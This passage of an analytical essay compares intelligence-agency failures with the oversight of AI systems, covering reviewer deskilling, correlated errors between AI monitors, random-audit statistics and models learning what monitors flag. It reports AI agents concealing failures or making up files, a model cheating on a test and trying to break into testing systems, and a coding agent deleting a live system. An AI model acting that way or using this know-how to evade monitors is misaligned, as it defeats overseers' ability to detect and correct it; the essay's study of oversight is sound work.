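The public's higher rate is weak evidence that skilled people defer. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public's rate was still higher after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suspect that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped the cadets, but they did not test the training itself. Horowitz told Defense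 One (2026) that what cadets learn is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was much more common than excessive trust. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine of every ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

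Distrust of an automated system can still be deadly. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

In the other experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detail about the evidence. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution about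 relying on a single study.

People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. In a comment on Schneier on Security's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader contrasted the experiment with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong. The experiment could not settle this, since no participant was under pressure to find targets for a war.

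Reluctance to approve a strike is also different from the ability to spot a bad recommendation. An officer who distrusts everything the AI recommends will stop some mistaken strikes without noticing what was wrong with them, and will reject sound advice as well.

The West Point experiment could not test what people do when a system raises no alarm, because the cadets always answered first and then heard the advice. For monitoring, this is the largest gap. Israel's leaders in 1973, by contrast, took comfort from devices that had reported nothing. Someone who relies on an AI monitor is in much the same position for every record it does not flag.

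### Whether human review catches errors

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer who behaves this way adds less than an independent check would, even though she would truthfully say that she doesn't trust the AI.

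The researchers calculated that decisions would be most accurate if the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high and people got the rest, along with its predictions. This is sensible for a single batch of claims. Over several years, it would create the job Bainbridge worried about, in which people get only the hard cases and have no easy ones to practise on.

Better AI also gives reviewers less practice at finding mistakes. Someone who checks 50 decisions a day will see an error every other day if one decision in 100 is wrong, but only about once a month if one in 1,000 is wrong. An older review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

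A reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors may still let fewer through if errors are rarer. If she catches 80 percent of errors when one decision in 100 is wrong, two in every 1,000 decisions will be wrong after review. If she catches only 30 percent when one decision in 1,000 is wrong, fewer than one in 1,000 will be wrong after review. This is an improvement unless the remaining errors are the most harmful ones, as they could be if an AI agent were hiding something.

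Mitchell and her co-authors argue that AI agents make review harder than earlier software did. Someone checking a medical scan has one output to judge, but someone supervising an agent has to follow its plan, its tools and a long series of actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them, usually while doing her own work. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests she stops reading them closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time they know less about the code, so they find even simple faults harder to fix. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approval could reinforce behaviour a careful reviewer would have stopped.

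Each step is believable, and the paper connects them well. But it is a position paper, and much of its support comes from other kinds of automation and from programmers' descriptions of their own habits. Its claim that overseeing AI "degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence supports. Approving work out of fatigue and taking shortcuts are signs of deference, which may pass with rest or a different interface. To show that supervising agents causes lasting skill loss, researchers would have to test the same reviewers without AI over months or years, as the Norwegians tested their doctors.

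There is even less evidence from intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had studied AI for collecting and analysing open-source material far more than for verifying it, and that few tests had involved human analysts. They advise leaving verification to analysts. That may well be right, but it makes analysts the final safeguard when almost nobody has measured how often they verify material correctly.

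### What nobody knows about whole organisations

Fan concludes that the evidence does not show whether whole populations lose judgment when AI does the work. AI companies have records of how people use AI in millions of conversations, but these do not measure how well people work without it. Experiments do measure unaided ability, but the ones she reviews involve about a thousand people at most and usually test them within weeks.

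No published study has followed an intelligence agency or AI company for years to see whether its staff become worse at judging what their AI systems produce. Adding up results for individuals would not answer that question. A few people who keep in practice might catch what their colleagues miss. But colleagues who all consult the same model may make the same mistake, which would make a second opinion of little use.

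An organisation can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no individual loses it. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and every replacement has learned the job with AI, then after seven years more than half of the staff will never have done it any other way. The trials with students and developers suggest that whether this is harmful depends on how the newcomers learned. Testing the experienced staff in the first year would not detect the change. Managers can speed it up by hiring fewer beginners or removing specialists. Some early studies cited by Fan have found that firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners, and Unit 8200 reportedly removed some of its Arabic experts.

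Some of these skills may not matter. Van de Sande and his co-authors compare medical AI to calculators, and few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. The comparison works if the tool is reliable and someone can easily check its answers. It is less reassuring for people who oversee AI, because they risk losing the ability they need to tell whether the tool is reliable.

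## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight

Some of the mechanisms that recur in the historical cases should be easier to correct in AI oversight, because an AI company can experiment on its own models. It can copy a model, put it through the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and run it again. Nobody can rerun October 1973 to find out what Eli Zeira's devices would have picked up if he had switched them on a week earlier. Other mechanisms may be harder to correct, because an AI monitor interprets what it collects and may have the same faults as the model it monitors.

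### What a company can do that a spy agency could not

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of this advantage. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. By contrast, after American agencies missed India's 1974 nuclear test, they had to wait for India to prepare another before they could find out whether they had learned from the failure.

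A rerun is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way both times, and it may not if it can distinguish a test from real work.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 specialists about using intelligence methods to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One investigator called the comparison with human adversaries "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts who discover a new Russian-backed hacking group can draw on decades of writing about what Russian governments want, but they would have nothing comparable for a rogue AI.

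Bollinger and colleagues think this is true of an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but much less true of one that goes wrong inside the organisation using it, which they consider the more immediate danger. In December 2025 one of Amazon's coding agents, assigned a routine fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Investigators of such a case know what task the agent had, what it could access and whom it was working for, which is far more than the CIA knew about the Shah's opponents.

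Another specialist said that nobody can detect an AI system's goals, only its behaviour. If so, AI monitors resemble the early satellites, which revealed capabilities well but intentions poorly. But a model's written reasoning is more like an intercepted order, because it can contain the plan itself.

### Reading everything

James Schlesinger and his colleagues found in 1971 that intelligence agencies were treating more raw material as a substitute for analysis. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted the sessions its monitors covered and assumed it knew what happened in them. There is no public evidence that a company has done this, but the temptation is the same because coverage is easy to count. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

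The analogy with intelligence agencies fails because an AI monitor also interprets the material it collects. The scarce resource is then people who can tell whether the monitor interpreted it correctly.

A company short of such people may add a second monitor to catch what the first misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10 problems in 100, and the company acts on a flag from either. If their errors are independent, the second monitor will miss about one of the 10 problems that got past the first, so together they miss 1 percent. If both miss the same 10 problems, they still miss 10 percent together. In between, the joint miss rate is 1 percent plus 9 percentage points multiplied by the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

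Kohli (2026) measured such correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from the other or contradicted it. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the two monitors in the example would jointly miss about 4.5 percent of problems, more than four times as many as independent monitors would.

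Kohli also calculated that the panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), where 8 is the number of other judges and 0.39 is the correlation. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have all been wrong together. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

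These were short language puzzles, and people disagreed about many of them, so the correlation could be quite different for monitors checking whether an agent has disabled a log. But on other tasks, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models tended to be wrong on the same cases as a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, although it covered only two judges of that kind.

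The evidence conflicts on whether buying the second monitor from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A company would have to measure how often its monitors make the same errors on its own cases. People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli's comparable figures for human annotators run from 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

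Shared faults matter even more between a monitor and the model it watches. French intelligence misjudged Vladimir Putin in 2022 by assuming that he reasoned as the French did. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may actually reason as the agent does, which could help it follow the agent's actions. But it could also accept a bad justification for the same reason the agent did.

### When the monitor raises no alarm

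Like Israel's leaders in 1973, an AI company may mistake a lack of warnings for safety when its monitors flag nothing or a new model passes all its tests. OpenAI's long-running model shows that a model can do well on tests and still have real failures, but it doesn't show that anyone relied too heavily on the test results.

A company can test its AI monitor on known cases, whereas Israel could not stage an Egyptian attack to find out whether its devices would detect it. AISI ran such a test on a monitor designed to detect models cheating on tests. Staff manually identified examples of cheating and used them to estimate how often the monitor missed one. They treat the monitor's counts as minimums. However, this method tests the monitor only on cheating that people were able to find.

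People can also audit a random sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag. If a share *p* of all unflagged cases were problems, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Auditors who find no problems in *n* cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share of problems among unflagged cases is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent after 300 clean cases and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

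This assurance is weaker than it sounds. It limits the share of unflagged cases that are harmful, but the monitor could still miss most harmful cases. Among a million unflagged sessions, a rate just under 1 percent would allow nearly 10,000 harmful ones. If the monitor had caught 100 others, it could have missed about 99 percent of all harmful sessions.

Random audits are also poor at finding rare problems. In the earlier example of layered monitoring, 19 harmful sessions in a million never reached a person. People would have to read about 158,000 randomly chosen sessions without finding a problem to show that the rate was no higher than that. At half an hour per session, this would take 40 people about a year.

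The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every problem they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*, so 300 clean cases support a miss rate of less than 2 percent rather than 1 percent. The audit's results would not reveal the difference. If auditors lost skill, they would find fewer problems and the monitor would seem to be improving.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If auditors catch 15 of 20, their recognition rate is roughly 75 percent and the limit becomes about 4/*n*. Twenty is too few for a precise estimate, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

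### Models that learn what monitors look for

When the United States protested in 1995 about India's preparations for a nuclear test, India learned which signs had revealed them. If a developer penalised a model during training for whatever the monitor flagged, the model might similarly learn to stop producing the signs but keep the behaviour. OpenAI treats this as a design problem and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their behaviour or evade the monitor.

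The decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues measured need not mean that models have adapted to their monitors, since part of it could come from greater ability even if nothing in the models' training rewarded concealment. India's engineers, by contrast, knew whom they were hiding from. A developer also has some control over what its models learn, since it can keep monitoring results out of their training.

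The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected some signs to lose their value quickly. One AI agent had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but a later agent could pause at night. The specialists had more confidence in signs such as an agent doing far more than its task required. A company that publishes the signs it relies on helps outsiders check its methods, but may also help future models avoid showing those signs.

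### Findings without labels

In 2023 Israeli commanders could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. The same thing could happen in an AI company if an incident summary did not distinguish what an engineer saw in a log from what one model inferred from another model's report. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, so the main reason to worry about it is the Israeli example.

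There is better evidence that agents' accounts of their own work can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or making up files. A reader therefore needs to know whether a statement comes from the agent's summary or the log.

Labeling where a finding came from should be easier in AI oversight than in espionage. Intelligence officers sometimes hide a source's identity to protect someone's life, while a company's software can automatically log which model produced a finding and which records it used. A label with only the words "AI-generated" will become useless if most documents carry it. It would be more helpful to record whether a person checked the finding and whether two findings came from the same original source. A record of shared sources might have exposed how much of the Iraq estimate depended on Curveball.

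### Warnings that stop halfway

V., the Israeli specialist on Hamas, reached the right conclusion, but her superiors did not believe her. An employee of an AI company who thinks a model is unsafe could also be disbelieved. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six incident reports, commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. This makes it harder for the company to conceal an incident it has recognised, but an employee whose managers do not believe there has been an incident needs a different kind of protection.

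A warning can also come from the monitor. Managers cannot intimidate a monitor, which has no career to protect, but they can raise the score at which it sends an alert, and they will want to after too many false alarms. False alarms reduce trust in a monitor just as the false alarm of May 1973 reduced David Elazar's credibility. AISI's staff adjusted their cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which is good practice, and also estimated how much cheating it missed. A team that measured only false alarms could keep raising the alert threshold and think the monitor was improving, even if it was missing more cheating.

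### How quickly oversight can recover

Software recovers much faster than a workforce. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after an incident, reported in August 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. By then the institute had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By contrast, George Tenet was asking in 2004 for five more years to rebuild the CIA's clandestine service.

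The institute still had its staff, so it had to change its systems but not replace its experts. The CIA's experience is a better guide to what would happen if a company lost the people who can judge whether a monitor is right. No AI company is publicly known to have cut such a group and then tried to rebuild it, so nobody can say how long rebuilding would take.

Reviewers' expertise may also go out of date faster than case officers' did. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. If training a reviewer took two years, the models would have changed several times before she finished. This pace of change is a reason to keep a core of reviewers who learn continuously, though it also makes their present skills less valuable.

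### Whether human judgment is window dressing

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that in some systems it is a mistake to rely on human judgment at all. The paper is about AI agents built on language models that combine drone video, intercepts and reports into one picture of a battlefield. These agents decide which sensors to consult, how to settle conflicts between them and when to ask a person.

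Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must be part of the explanation for what happened. She compares an officer who approves the agent's target to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police chose to pass on explains the mistake. She concludes that if an agent has chosen the evidence, a final human signature is "little more than window-dressing". It may also do harm by distracting governments from measures that would work better.

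She anticipates the reply that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She answers that the agent makes new plans as conditions change, so the designers' intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike. She also doesn't think people could supervise the agent directly, because it makes too many decisions too quickly. They would need another AI to supervise it, and would then be judging whether the software was performing as expected, not whether the target was the right one.

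I think she is right about final signatures. Her argument is less convincing against human judgment in general, and she does not take it that far. She thinks human control can improve the safety of simpler systems, such as software that recognises objects, and she admits it is unclear how widely armies use the agents she describes.

Leaders depended on other people's selection of evidence long before AI. When Moshe Dayan asked about the Egyptian telephone lines in 1973, Zeira's answer shaped what Dayan could decide. By Davidovic's standard, Zeira's judgment explains Israel's unreadiness better than Dayan's does. But the Agranat Commission could question Zeira and hold him responsible. An AI agent may leave a better record of its choices than Zeira did, yet nobody can hold it responsible for them. This supports Davidovic's worry about accountability.

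In AI oversight, unlike on a battlefield, people often have time to look at the original records. Davidovic finds it hard to imagine any way of overseeing such agents, even afterwards, that does not depend on an AI agent. A random audit is one such way, because an auditor who picks a session at random and reads its log does not rely on an agent's selection of what to show her. If the log is so long that she needs an AI summary, Davidovic's objection applies again. An audit can help a company decide how far to trust its monitor, but it comes too late to prevent a strike.

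Companies can test whether their human review works by mixing deliberately bad recommendations in with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones reviewers reject. Bollinger and colleagues note that oversight fails when people have to work too fast or cannot see the underlying data, and such a test should expose both problems. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard until it has fixed the cause.

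Davidovic recommends better testing and system components that follow fixed rules, leaving nothing for a language model to interpret. She also wants limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome. These measures still require skilled people, because someone has to decide what the tests should look for and whether a result makes sense, which takes more expertise than signing off.

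### Measures and their costs

The cheapest useful measure is probably a regular random audit. Reading 300 unflagged sessions a month, at half an hour each, takes 150 hours, or about one full-time reviewer. The company would also need someone to write convincing errors and plant them in the sessions to test whether the auditors catch them.

Reviewers can keep in practice by doing some of their work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If they spend one day in ten this way, the company loses up to a tenth of what they would have produced with AI. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. Reviewers could also write down their own view before seeing the AI's, which takes extra time on every case. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly reviewers approve cases, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

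Labels are easy to attach when a finding first enters the system but harder to keep accurate, because people and models later summarise, merge and rewrite the findings.

An independent source should depend on a different kind of evidence, such as records of network traffic. A second language model reading the same transcript is not independent in this sense. AISI gave a model a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Network records can be ambiguous, however, and someone has to investigate the extra false alarms.

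Outside organisations can provide another kind of independence. Bollinger and colleagues want a monitoring body with long-term funding from outside the AI industry, and advise treating companies' safety reports as statements by an interested party. Companies would have to give up some secrecy, since many of the most useful records are private. Monitoring also depends on their cooperation, which they may not give. AISI, for example, is working towards voluntary best practice and not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

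A protected channel for dissent should lead to someone who can order an investigation and does not answer to the managers whose judgment is in question. Most warnings will be wrong. If one in 20 is right and each takes ten hours to examine, the company needs 200 hours of work to find each real problem. It also has to protect employees whose warnings are wrong, or the one who is right may stay silent. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever approves an AI system's output should not benefit from approving it.

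The remaining measure is to work out, before cutting human reviewers, what it would take to replace them. Suppose a company saves $3 million a year by dismissing 15 of its 20 reviewers, who cost $200,000 a year each. Replacing the 15 later would cost $4.5 million, made up of $100,000 each for recruitment and training and a year's pay before they were useful. If the company changed its mind after two years, it would have saved $6 million and still be $1.5 million ahead.

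On these invented figures, any cut that lasts longer than 18 months pays for itself. But the figures leave out the problems missed during the year in which five people have to do the work of 20 while training 15 newcomers. If those problems cost more than $1.5 million, the cut loses money. The company should estimate that cost while it still has all 20 reviewers, because they know best what five people would miss.
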